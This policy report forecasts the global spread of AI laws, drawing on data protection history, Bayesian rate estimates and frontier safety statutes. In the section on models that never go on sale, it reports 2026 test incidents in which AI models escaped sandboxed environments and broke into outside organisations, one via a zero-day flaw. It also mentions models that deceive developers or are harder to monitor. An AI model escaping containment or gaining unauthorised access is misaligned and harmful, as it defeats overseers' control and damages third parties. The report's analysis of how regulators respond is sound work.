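Data protection laws took decades to spread, but their content went out of date slowly. The principles in Convention 108 of 1981, such as accuracy and security, still applied to websites and phones. A threshold measured in computing operations goes out of date much faster. If the largest training runs grow threefold a year, they will be 81 times larger after four years, about as long as a typical privacy bill seems to have been pending. Models at today's threshold would then be far behind the frontier.

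Developers are also learning to get more from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. SB 53's preamble says that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that legislators may then need to act again.

But legislatures can move faster than the privacy averages suggest. California's legislators proposed SB 53 in January 2025, and the state enacted it that September. Even counting from early 2024, when a state senator introduced a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, the effort took about twenty months. A narrow law for a few companies probably needs less negotiation than a law for a whole economy.

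A law can also let officials update its details. California's technology department has to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. New York went further and gave its financial regulator broad power to write rules, including new reporting requirements. An early rule that officials can revise may be worth more than a better rule passed five years later. If so, the date of a first statute will be a poorer measure of progress than it was for privacy.

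### Models that never go on sale

The EU influences foreign developers mainly through access to its market. If a developer keeps its most capable model for its own researchers, the EU has no sales of that model to restrict. The model can still cause harm outside the company, as two incidents showed in the summer of 2026.

During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models escaped from environments meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, they used a zero-day flaw, one the software's makers did not yet know about. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

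*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the Commission's response. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

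Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters that this puts testing out of the Act's reach. Both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing argument, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument has some force, since a developer that sells a model in Europe has to assess and reduce the model's risks, and how it handles its tests is evidence of how well it does so. But the argument wouldn't apply to a model that the developer never offers to anyone. If the Commission loses on this point,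 the EU's coverage will be much narrower than it appears from the table of developers.

California law avoids part of the problem because it applies to companies that train models, whether or not they sell them. A large developer's safety framework has to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer also has to send the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months. New York will require the same from 2027.

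Even so, the two summer incidents probably did not require a report under SB 53, which covers internal use in principle but sets a very high bar for reporting. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk only at the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Nobody has reported deaths or damage on that scale from either break-in. A model that deceives its developer to defeat safety controls also counts as an incident, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

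### Models that anyone can download

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, publish the weights of their models, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy and change it, for example to remove its safety training. The EU can fine a developer and order it to stop distributing a model, but it can't recall the copies. A regulator that finds a company misusing personal data can at least order the company to stop and to delete the data.

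Regulators can still act before a developer publishes a model. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few companies can do it, and each of them has staff, premises and assets that a court can reach. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to downloadable models too. Under SB 53, giving others a model to copy or modify counts as a release, so the developer has to publish its risk assessments by then.

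This works only for a developer within the regulator's reach. If a Chinese company publishes a model and thousands of people in California download it, SB 53 gives the state little to enforce. The law also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning toward a model's total, so a small firm that modifies a very large downloaded model could count as a frontier developer. But with less than $500 million in revenue, it would face only the lighter duties.

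New York's amendments opened another gap by dropping the original act's coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can have much of a frontier model's ability while staying below the threshold. Downloadable models are probably the hardest of these problems for national laws, because they weaken the main advantage of regulating a concentrated industry.

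### A strategic asset

Many governments now think national power depends on frontier AI, but few thought it depended on having the most data about their own shoppers and patients. Governments have long wanted access to personal data for policing and intelligence, though, and the two failed data arrangements between the EU and the United States show how far that could obstruct privacy rules.

In June 2026 the United States placed an export control on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that two months later Ha Jung-woo, South Korea's new AI policy chief, warned that such controls could return at any time and said the country had to keep building its own models. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fear of losing access to foreign models had already sped up the government's plan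 for a Korean model to defend critical infrastructure.

A government in this position has less reason to burden its own developers. If several countries succeed in building frontier models, three or four laws will no longer be enough for high coverage, and the number of adopting countries will matter more than it does now.

Strategic importance can also lead to tighter control. A government that sees a model as a national asset wants to know what it can do and whether a rival could steal it, and rules on testing and security help with both. The export control shows that the United States can restrict a frontier model without Congress passing a safety law. But such a measure governs who may use a model more than how safely the developer builds it. Forecasters who count only statutes will miss export controls like this one, as well as China's ministerial rules.

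### Checking a developer's tests

A privacy regulator can do much of its work by reading documents, such as checking whether a company has a legal ground for using data or answered a customer's request in time. To check a claim that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator needs access to the model, specialists who can test it and a secure place to do so, and few governments have all three.

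The EU has more capacity than most, but it still relies heavily on what companies tell it. Several campaign groups and researchers pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their request that the EU learn to verify such claims, for instance about computing use and test results. Verification may be getting harder. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are more difficult to monitor.

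Weak enforcement was common in data protection too, where it left some violations unpunished. It could be more serious for frontier AI, because a safety regulator that misses one dangerous model may have failed at its main task.

Because frontier developers are so few, the world needs only a few capable regulators. Other countries could rely on those regulators' findings, much as small states rely on larger ones to certify aircraft. Developers can also pay for the work. New York will charge them a fee to cover the costs of its new office, and Australia plans to require independent evaluations. A shortage of testers is therefore a good reason to doubt that a hundred countries will enforce frontier rules, but a weaker reason to doubt that the three or four most important jurisdictions will.

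### Do shocks speed up legislation?

The 2026 incidents have drawn a quick political response. Australia announced its plan for a frontier safety law about two months after it learned of the break-in. The law would require incident reports and create a new regulator, but Australia has not yet set thresholds or dates. The history of privacy laws can help show whether shocks usually lead to legislation.

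If Edward Snowden's surveillance leaks of June 2013 had made governments rush to pass privacy laws, Greenleaf's count should have risen faster afterwards.

| Period | New countries | Average per year | Hazard, pool of 215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 28 | 7.0 | 5.8% |
| 2014–2019 | 34 | 5.7 | 6.3% |

The number of first laws per year fell, and the share of countries still without one that adopted one hardly changed. The leaks had more effect on the Safe Harbor, which they helped to end. They also strengthened support for the GDPR, which the Commission had proposed in 2012, but the EU didn't adopt it until almost three years after the leaks.

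California passed its privacy law in June 2018, three months after newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Campaigners had already gathered the signatures for a public vote on a similar measure, and legislators acted partly to get them to withdraw it. No other state passed a comprehensive privacy law until 2021.

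The other case is breach notification. In 2005, California's 2002 law forced the data broker ChoicePoint to tell victims in the state that it had sold their personal records to identity thieves. Many other states then passed notification laws, and they had California's text to copy.

Shocks seem to speed up laws when a legislature is already considering a drafted text, but they do much less when a government would have to start from nothing. This is moderately encouraging for frontier AI rules, because SB 53 is short and New York has shown that legislators can copy it within months. Shocks can also slow laws down, as Covid-19 did with privacy laws in 2020.

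The AI incidents so far have been only a mild test of how governments respond. Neither break-in caused known injuries, and no national legislature has yet passed a frontier safety law because of either one. An accident that killed people would be a much stronger shock than any in the privacy record, so that record can't show how governments would respond to one.

### Congress and a global pact

Congress's decision on whether to override state AI laws will probably affect coverage the most. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override those laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

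Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set uniform national rules on transparency, independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the sponsors' summary). The audits would go beyond anything in California or New York law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that by mid-September Congress was still far from agreement and President Trump still opposed regulation.

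The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members but notes that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a strict law would need many Republican votes.

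Congress could change coverage in either direction:

- **A federal safety law** like the FRONTIER Act would bind all five American developers in the table, with stricter checks than they face now. It would also add the United States to the national count.
- **Preemption without comparable duties** would remove the state laws, and SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms. The EU's rules would then be the main binding safety rules for American developers, with their uncertain reach over internal testing.
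- **Continued deadlock** would leave the states in charge. New York has already begun registering companies, and other states could copy the same text.

None of these outcomes depends much on how many other countries have an AI law. Preemption is the main short-term risk, because the White House has been urging it since March and companies would prefer one set of rules to several. The new majority in Congress makes preemption that imposes no duties less likely than it was before the elections.

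The EU hopes that the elections will also help it reach an international agreement. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact. Virkkunen is raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and will probably happen again. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening in working with Congress but expects this to take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the groups behind the open letter want the EU to support.

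International AI safety rules face large obstacles. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the head of the American delegation said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, but safety campaigners criticised it as too general to protect anyone. Presidents Trump and Xi ruled out AI regulation in September, even though the agent incidents were already public. Congress can't negotiate a treaty on the president's behalf, and the Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve one.

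A pact without the United States or China could still attract dozens of signatories, as the privacy treaties did. It would quickly raise the number of countries with binding rules, but most of the companies that train frontier models would remain outside it.

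## What forecast follows from the record?

A forecast of how many countries will adopt AI laws needs a pool of possible adopters, a rate of adoption and reasons to adjust that rate. The numbers below are this report's own estimates unless a source is named, and readers who disagree with an input can change it and recalculate the forecast.

In early December 2026, 164 countries outside the EU had no tier (b) law, meaning a binding general AI law with penalties. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein will take over the AI Act through the European Economic Area, which leaves about 160 countries with a decision to make. If a share h of those without a law adopts one each year, then after t years

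new adopters = 160 × (1 − (1 − h)^t)

Five countries would adopt an AI law within five years at an annual rate of 0.6%, roughly the rate for data protection laws in the 1970s and 1980s. The number would rise to 43 at the 6% rate of the 2010s and to 66 at the 10% rate of the 2020s. The highest figure is 13 times the lowest, so the forecast depends most on which period of data protection history resembles the present.

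### Starting the clock in 1973, 1995 or 2016

The AI Act took effect in August 2024. A forecaster could compare that date with Sweden's first data protection law in 1973, the EU's Directive in 1995 or its adoption of the GDPR in 2016. The last column of the table shows how many tier (b) laws outside the EU each comparison implies for the period up to December 2026, against an actual total of three.

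| Comparison | Privacy hazard at the matching stage | New adopters by the end of 2031 | Implied adopters, August 2024 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 0.6% | 5 | 2 |
| 1995 | 1.1%, then about 2% | 15 | 4 |
| 2016 | 6–10% | 43–66 | 23 |

The case for 1973 is that AI statutes are a new kind of law. Few regulators have enforced one, and the early adopters disagree about what it should contain. But in 1973 there were few computers outside large organisations, and many of today's countries were not yet independent. AI also gets far more attention from legislators than data protection did then. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), updated monthly, listed AI-related activity in 68 countries' parliaments by May 2026. Six years after Sweden passed its data protection law, only about ten countries had one.

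The comparison with 1995 fits the AI Act's legal position better, since the Directive was also a European standard that affected foreign companies. But about 30 countries already had data protection laws by then, and the Directive drew on two decades of national experience. It also included an adequacy test, which the AI Act lacks.

When the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, well over a hundred countries already had a data protection law, so those that passed one later were following an established practice. AI rules have no such group of earlier adopters, which makes 2016 a weaker starting point for the comparison. The case for using it is that most countries now have a data protection regulator that could take on AI, and many have officials who have already adapted one long European text.

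The 2016 comparison also fits the evidence badly. If the true hazard had been 6% and governments decided independently, the chance of seeing three or fewer adoptions would be less than one in a million. Governments don't decide independently, but allowing for that would not explain the difference between the 3 adoptions observed and the 23 expected. The wave may only be late, because governments that began drafting in 2024 have not had time to finish. But the Commission published its draft AI Act in 2021, so they had three years' notice of its main features. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the 1973 or the 1995 comparison fits better.

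### Updating on three adoptions

A gamma-Poisson calculation combines a starting belief about a rate with the events seen since. The Poisson part gives the chance of each possible number of adoptions if countries act independently at a constant rate. The gamma part is a curve that describes how plausible each rate is. Two numbers, a and b, determine the curve, and a forecaster can think of them as imaginary past data: a adoptions in b country-years. Updating means adding the real data to the imaginary data:

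estimated hazard = (a + adoptions observed) / (b + country-years observed)

A reasonable starting point is one adoption in 50 country-years, which averages 2% a year, the 1995 figure. This starting estimate is weak, with a 90% range of about 0.1% to 6%. Since August 2024, three countries have adopted a tier (b) law in 389 country-years. Adding these to the starting point gives (1 + 3) / (50 + 389), or 0.9% a year, with an 80% interval of 0.4% to 1.5%.

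| Starting belief | a | b | Hazard after updating | New adopters in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973, 0.6% | 1 | 167 | 0.7% | 6 |
| 1995, 2% | 1 | 50 | 0.9% | 7 |
| 2016, 8% | 1 | 12.5 | 1.0% | 8 |
| 2016, 8%, held firmly | 8 | 100 | 2.2% | 17 |

The choice of starting date now matters much less. A forecaster who starts with a weak belief in any of the three ends up expecting six to eight new adopters. Even someone who gives the 2016 comparison as much weight as eight observed adoptions has to cut the rate by almost three quarters.

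With only three adoptions, each classification decision moves the result by about a quarter. Without Kazakhstan, the hazard would be 0.7%. Uzbekistan is a borderline case. Morrison Foerster describes amendments there, in force since January 2026, that set basic safeguards for AI and penalise its unlawful use to process or spread personal data. The estimates here exclude Uzbekistan because the penalty covers only one kind of harm. Counting both Uzbekistan and Russia would raise adoptions to five and the hazard to 1.4%.

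### Does the last rate predict the next one?

The updated hazard describes the recent past, and the privacy series is a way to test whether such a rate continues. At the end of each decade, a forecaster could have calculated that decade's hazard and assumed it would hold for the next. The table shows the results for a pool of 215 countries.

| Forecast made at the end of | Expected new countries | Actual new countries |
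|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 14 | 10 |
| 1989 | 10 | 20 |
| 1999 | 18 | 40 |
| 2009 | 31 | 62 |
| 2019 (up to March 2025) | 20 | 30 |

For three consecutive decades, the method would have predicted about half the true number. Its prediction would have been slightly too high only at the beginning, when the privacy series was as young as the AI series is now. A forecast for AI should therefore allow for acceleration, but the privacy record gives no reason to expect it within the first ten years.

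Research on base rates is more encouraging, though it covers easier problems. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed forecasting from comparable past cases. Planners now use the method to correct optimistic budgets for railways and roads, where they can draw on hundreds of finished projects. In a forecasting tournament funded by the American government between 2011 and 2015, short training that included this method improved accuracy by roughly 6–11%, but most of the questions concerned events within about a year. Neither example shows how accurate a ten-year forecast from one long series will be.

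### Adjusting for the forces behind adoption

The observed rate of 0.9% already reflects most of what distinguishes AI laws from data protection laws. Countries that have adopted an AI law since 2024 had no prospect of an adequacy decision, so lowering the rate because AI has no adequacy test would count the same fact twice. The same applies to the AI Act's complexity and to the shortage of officials able to apply it, which *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists among the sources of "friction". The rate needs adjusting only for forces that will be stronger or weaker in the next five years than in the last two and a half.

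| Force | Multiply the rate by | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in progress, and copying among governments | 1.7 | 1.0–2.5 |
| No adequacy test | 0.9 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Trade pressure in both directions | 0.95 | 0.8–1.15 |
| AI incidents | 1.1 | 1.0–1.3 |
| **Combined** | **1.6** | **0.9–2.6** |

The largest factor combines two expected increases in the rate of adoption. The hazard for privacy laws roughly doubled each decade, which would multiply the rate by about 1.3 over the four years between the middle of the observed period and the middle of the next five years. Bills that governments began after 2024 should multiply it by perhaps another 1.5 as they reach a final vote. Together these would roughly double the rate, but adoption of AI laws may not accelerate as adoption of data protection laws did. A one in three chance that the rate stays flat lowers the factor from 2 to about 1.7.

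Some of the speed-up in the spread of data protection laws probably came from the EU's adequacy test and the dozens of national tests that followed. AI laws will have to spread without that help, so the forecast includes a small deduction, applied only to the acceleration borrowed from data protection.

Trade pressure could raise or lower the rate. President Trump has threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulation since February 2025, so the observed rate reflects that pressure for about 21 of its 28 months, whereas the pressure will apply throughout the forecast period. Some of the resistance is domestic. Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) reports complaints from European businesses and governments that the AI Act could hamper growth, and the IAPP calls the Act's passage a "high-water mark", followed by a trend towards looser limits. EU enlargement could raise the rate, because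 countries that want to join will have to adopt the AI Act. Earlier applicants granted exclusive rights over drug-trial data an average of four years before joining, so some of today's candidates may act well before they become members.

The AI incidents of 2026 have led to proposals but no national statute yet. They justify a modest increase in the forecast probability of binding rules, because past shocks sped up legislation mainly where a draft already existed.

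Multiplying 0.9% by 1.6 gives a hazard of about 1.5% a year. The combined range in the table treats the four factors as independent, because they are unlikely to all reach their extremes together.

Pending bills offer a separate check. The Inter-Parliamentary Union describes bills for a general AI law in at least 16 countries outside the EU, including Morocco, Egypt, Colombia and the Philippines. Three of these bills have passed one chamber: Brazil's, Chile's (in October 2025) and Bahrain's (in the upper house, in April 2024). Kenya's Senate began debating its bill in February 2026.

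About 20 data protection bills were pending at any time, and five or six countries a year enacted a law, or roughly one for every four pending bills. The same ratio would produce about 20 AI laws in five years. But Greenleaf counted only official bills, whereas many of the AI bills are rival proposals in the same legislature. The Philippine House alone had six comprehensive ones. Halving the estimate to account for rival bills gives 10 laws, close to the 12 implied by a hazard of 1.5%.

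### Estimates for 2031 and 2036

The forecast for 2036 assumes that the hazard rises by another 40% after 2031, as doubling each decade implies. The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals that combine the uncertainty in the observed rate, the range of the adjustments and chance.

| | December 2026 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier (a), any AI statute, outside the EU | 8 | 30 (17–50) | 55 (25–90) |
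| Tier (b), binding general law with penalties, outside the EU | 3 | 15 (6–28) | 30 (10–65) |
| Tier (c), safety duties on frontier developers, EU counted once | 2 | 6 (3–12) | 11 (4–30) |
| Share of tier (b) laws outside the EU that require a conformity assessment before launch | At least 1 of 3 | 40% (20–65%) | 45% (20–70%) |
| Coverage of frontier development, including models for internal use | About 80% | 80% (5–95%) | 85% (5–100%) |

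Adding the EU's 27 members and the three other countries of the European Economic Area brings the estimated number of countries with a tier (b) law in force to about 45 in 2031 and 60 in 2036, out of roughly 194. Data protection laws took about three decades, until the early 2000s, to reach 45 countries. AI laws would get there in seven years, but mainly because 30 of the 45 countries share one European statute.

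The tier (a) estimate uses the same method, with seven adoptions in about 380 country-years. Many governments will probably not pass any statute. Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Thailand launched an AI strategy and the United Arab Emirates set up a national AI and data authority. Neither step counts as an adoption, although the authority could later draft a law.

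The figures for tier (c) rest more on judgement. The formula suggests about six more adopters by 2031, but it is based on only one adoption, South Korea's. Most of the 160 countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so four more seems likelier. Australia, which has announced a frontier safety law, is the strongest candidate. Britain is another possible adopter. According to the *Policy Tracker* of the DCO, an intergovernmental organisation for the digital economy, the British government is examining whether planned cybersecurity legislation should cover serious AI incidents and near misses.

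More governments support rules for frontier AI than have enacted them. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reports that 20 governments and the EU adopted a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September 2026. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not join, according to the DCO. If all 20 governments turned the statement into law, the tier (c) count would pass the upper end of the 2031 interval, but coverage would hardly change.

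#### How similar will the laws be?

Labelling rules will probably appear in almost all tier (b) laws, and most laws will put heavier duties on riskier uses. Conformity assessments are much harder to copy because they need testing bodies and trained staff. The 40% estimate for 2031 assumes that some governments will follow Vietnam and somewhat more will follow South Korea, which leaves companies to review their own systems.

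Governments can also copy AI laws that serve other purposes. Xinhua reports that Russia's law lets the government require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only models developed by Russian companies. A country worried about dependence on American technology might find such a rule more useful than the European system of risk levels.

Text comparisons offer another test. The average pair of data protection laws had a cosine distance of 0.386. There is perhaps a 75% chance that the average pair of tier (b) AI laws in 2031 will have a larger distance. Shared vocabulary will reduce the distance, since the AI Act adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system.

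Simple scorecards are a poor substitute for such tests. *AI legislation*, a ranking of 178 countries by the consumer website Comparitech, awards one point for each of 14 features. Vietnam and South Korea each score 10, although they treat high-risk systems quite differently before launch.

#### Coverage depends on Congress

The coverage figures are again based on the assumption that the American companies account for 80% of frontier development and Mistral for 5%. They include only rules that also apply to models kept for internal use, as California's law does.

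There is roughly a 40% chance that by the end of 2031 Congress will have passed a federal safety law, a 40% chance that the states will still set the rules, and a 20% chance that Congress will have overridden state laws without imposing comparable duties. Coverage stays at 80% or more in the first two outcomes. In the third it falls to about 5%, because the EU's power over models that American companies never sell is uncertain. The 2031 interval is therefore very wide, but coverage near the middle of it, such as 40%, is unlikely.

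A federal AI law faces obstacles. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and that leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump on 29 September. The Democrats' victories in November improved the prospects for a law, but Trump, who prefers voluntary measures, can veto a bill until January 2029.

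### Published forecasts

The boldest published forecast is in the consultancy Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), which predicts that AI regulation will quadruple by 2030 and extend to 75% of the world's economies. The two figures are consistent if about 19% of economies regulate AI now. In February 2026, the EU's 27 members, China and the seven other countries with an AI statute made up 18% of the world's countries.

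To reach 75% by the end of 2030, about 110 more countries would have to adopt binding AI rules in under five years. Each year, about 22% of the countries still without such rules would have to adopt them, more than twice the fastest rate in the privacy series. If Gartner weights economies by size, or counts rules for single sectors, 75% is much easier to reach. Gartner made the prediction while describing a growing market for compliance software, so a broad definition seems likely.

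Questions on the forecasting website Metaculus are closer in definition but have attracted few forecasts. One Metaculus question (2025), on comprehensive national AI laws passed before 2030, had no forecasters by June 2026. *How many of the following countries will enact a national-level law*, on restrictions for high-risk systems before 2030, has an estimate of 7.72 but covers only a chosen list of countries. A hazard of 1.5% implies about ten tier (b) laws outside the EU by the end of 2029, which is at least compatible with that estimate.

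In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The question included regulations and executive orders as well as laws. The 40% estimate for a federal safety law is higher because it covers nearly three more years, extending into another presidential term, and takes account of the 2026 incidents and elections. On Metaculus, 22 forecasters gave a 16% chance of a treaty to control or monitor AI development that includes both the United States and China by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2035. Such a treaty could bring the Chinese developers under binding safety rules and raise coverage towards 100%.

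### Is one curve enough?

Governments influenced one another in adopting data protection laws, so the 172 adoptions are a single case of diffusion rather than independent tests of how fast a digital rule spreads. If the GDPR had failed in the European Parliament, the later part of the adoption curve might look very different.

We can judge how unusual that curve is by comparing it with the spread of other rules. Exclusive rights over drug-trial data spread from 14 countries to 74 between 1990 and about 2016, a hazard of roughly 1.5% a year. American states adopted comprehensive privacy laws at about 7% a year and breach-notification laws at 12.5% or more. The forecast for AI laws is at the low end of this range, close to the rate for drug-data rules. That match is partly a coincidence, because AI laws have spread without the trade pressure that accompanied the drug-data rules.

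Minimum ages for social media are a newer example. Australia passed the first nationwide ban, for children under 16, in late 2024. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, report that in October 2026 Greece's parliament restricted access for under-15s and Turkey required platforms to bar them. The EU has proposed a minimum age of 15 for opening an account independently. Voters understand the purpose of these rules, and a legislature can copy the central provision in a sentence. A general AI law has neither advantage, so the age limits are better evidence for how fast single-use AI rules, such as restrictions on chatbots for children, might spread than for how fast general AI laws might.

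All these examples are biased toward rules that spread, because researchers rarely compile fifty-year records of rules that few countries adopted. Failures are easy to find. Canada gave up its digital services tax and let its AI bill lapse. Most African Union members had not joined its data protection treaty by August 2025. Even the age limits have met setbacks. Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that France's Constitutional Council found parts of a bill restricting access for under-15s unconstitutional.

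No complete list of digital rules exists from which to calculate a failure rate, so the one in three chance that adoption of AI laws never accelerates is a rough allowance for the missing cases. If a reader who thinks most new kinds of law stall raised it to two in three, the first adjustment factor would fall from 1.7 to 1.3, and the 2031 estimate for tier (b) would fall from 15 to about 12. The change is small because the starting rate comes from AI laws and only the acceleration comes from privacy laws.

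### What should change the estimates

The simplest way to update the forecast is to repeat the calculation every year. The forecast implies two or three new tier (b) laws in 2027. If none passes, the unadjusted hazard falls from 0.9% to 0.7%, and the estimated number of laws outside the EU at the end of 2031 falls from 15 to 10. Two new laws would leave the estimate at 15, and five would raise it to 22.

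Some events should move the estimates before they show up in the count:

| Event | Change to the 2031 estimate |
|---|---|
| Brazil enacts its AI bill with penalties | Tier (b) up by 2, because several of its neighbours have bills pending |
| Brazil's bill lapses | Tier (b) down by 2 |
| The EU's high-risk duties start on time in December 2027 | Tier (b) up by 1 |
| The EU delays those duties again | Tier (b) down by 2 |
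| The United States imposes a tariff explicitly because of an AI law | Tier (b) down by 4 |
| The EU rewards countries whose AI laws match its own | Tier (b) up by 4 |
| Congress passes a federal safety law | Tier (c) up by 2, and the lower end of the coverage interval rises to about 75% |
| Congress overrides state laws without comparable duties | Central estimate of coverage falls to about 5% |
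| An AI accident kills many people | Tier (c) doubles to about 12 |

An early sign of American policy should come around the beginning of February 2027. A new federal task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", has promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If it recommends mandatory testing, the chance of a federal safety law by 2031 should rise from 40% to about 50%. If it only endorses the voluntary accord, the chance should fall by just a few points, because the administration's record already suggests that outcome.
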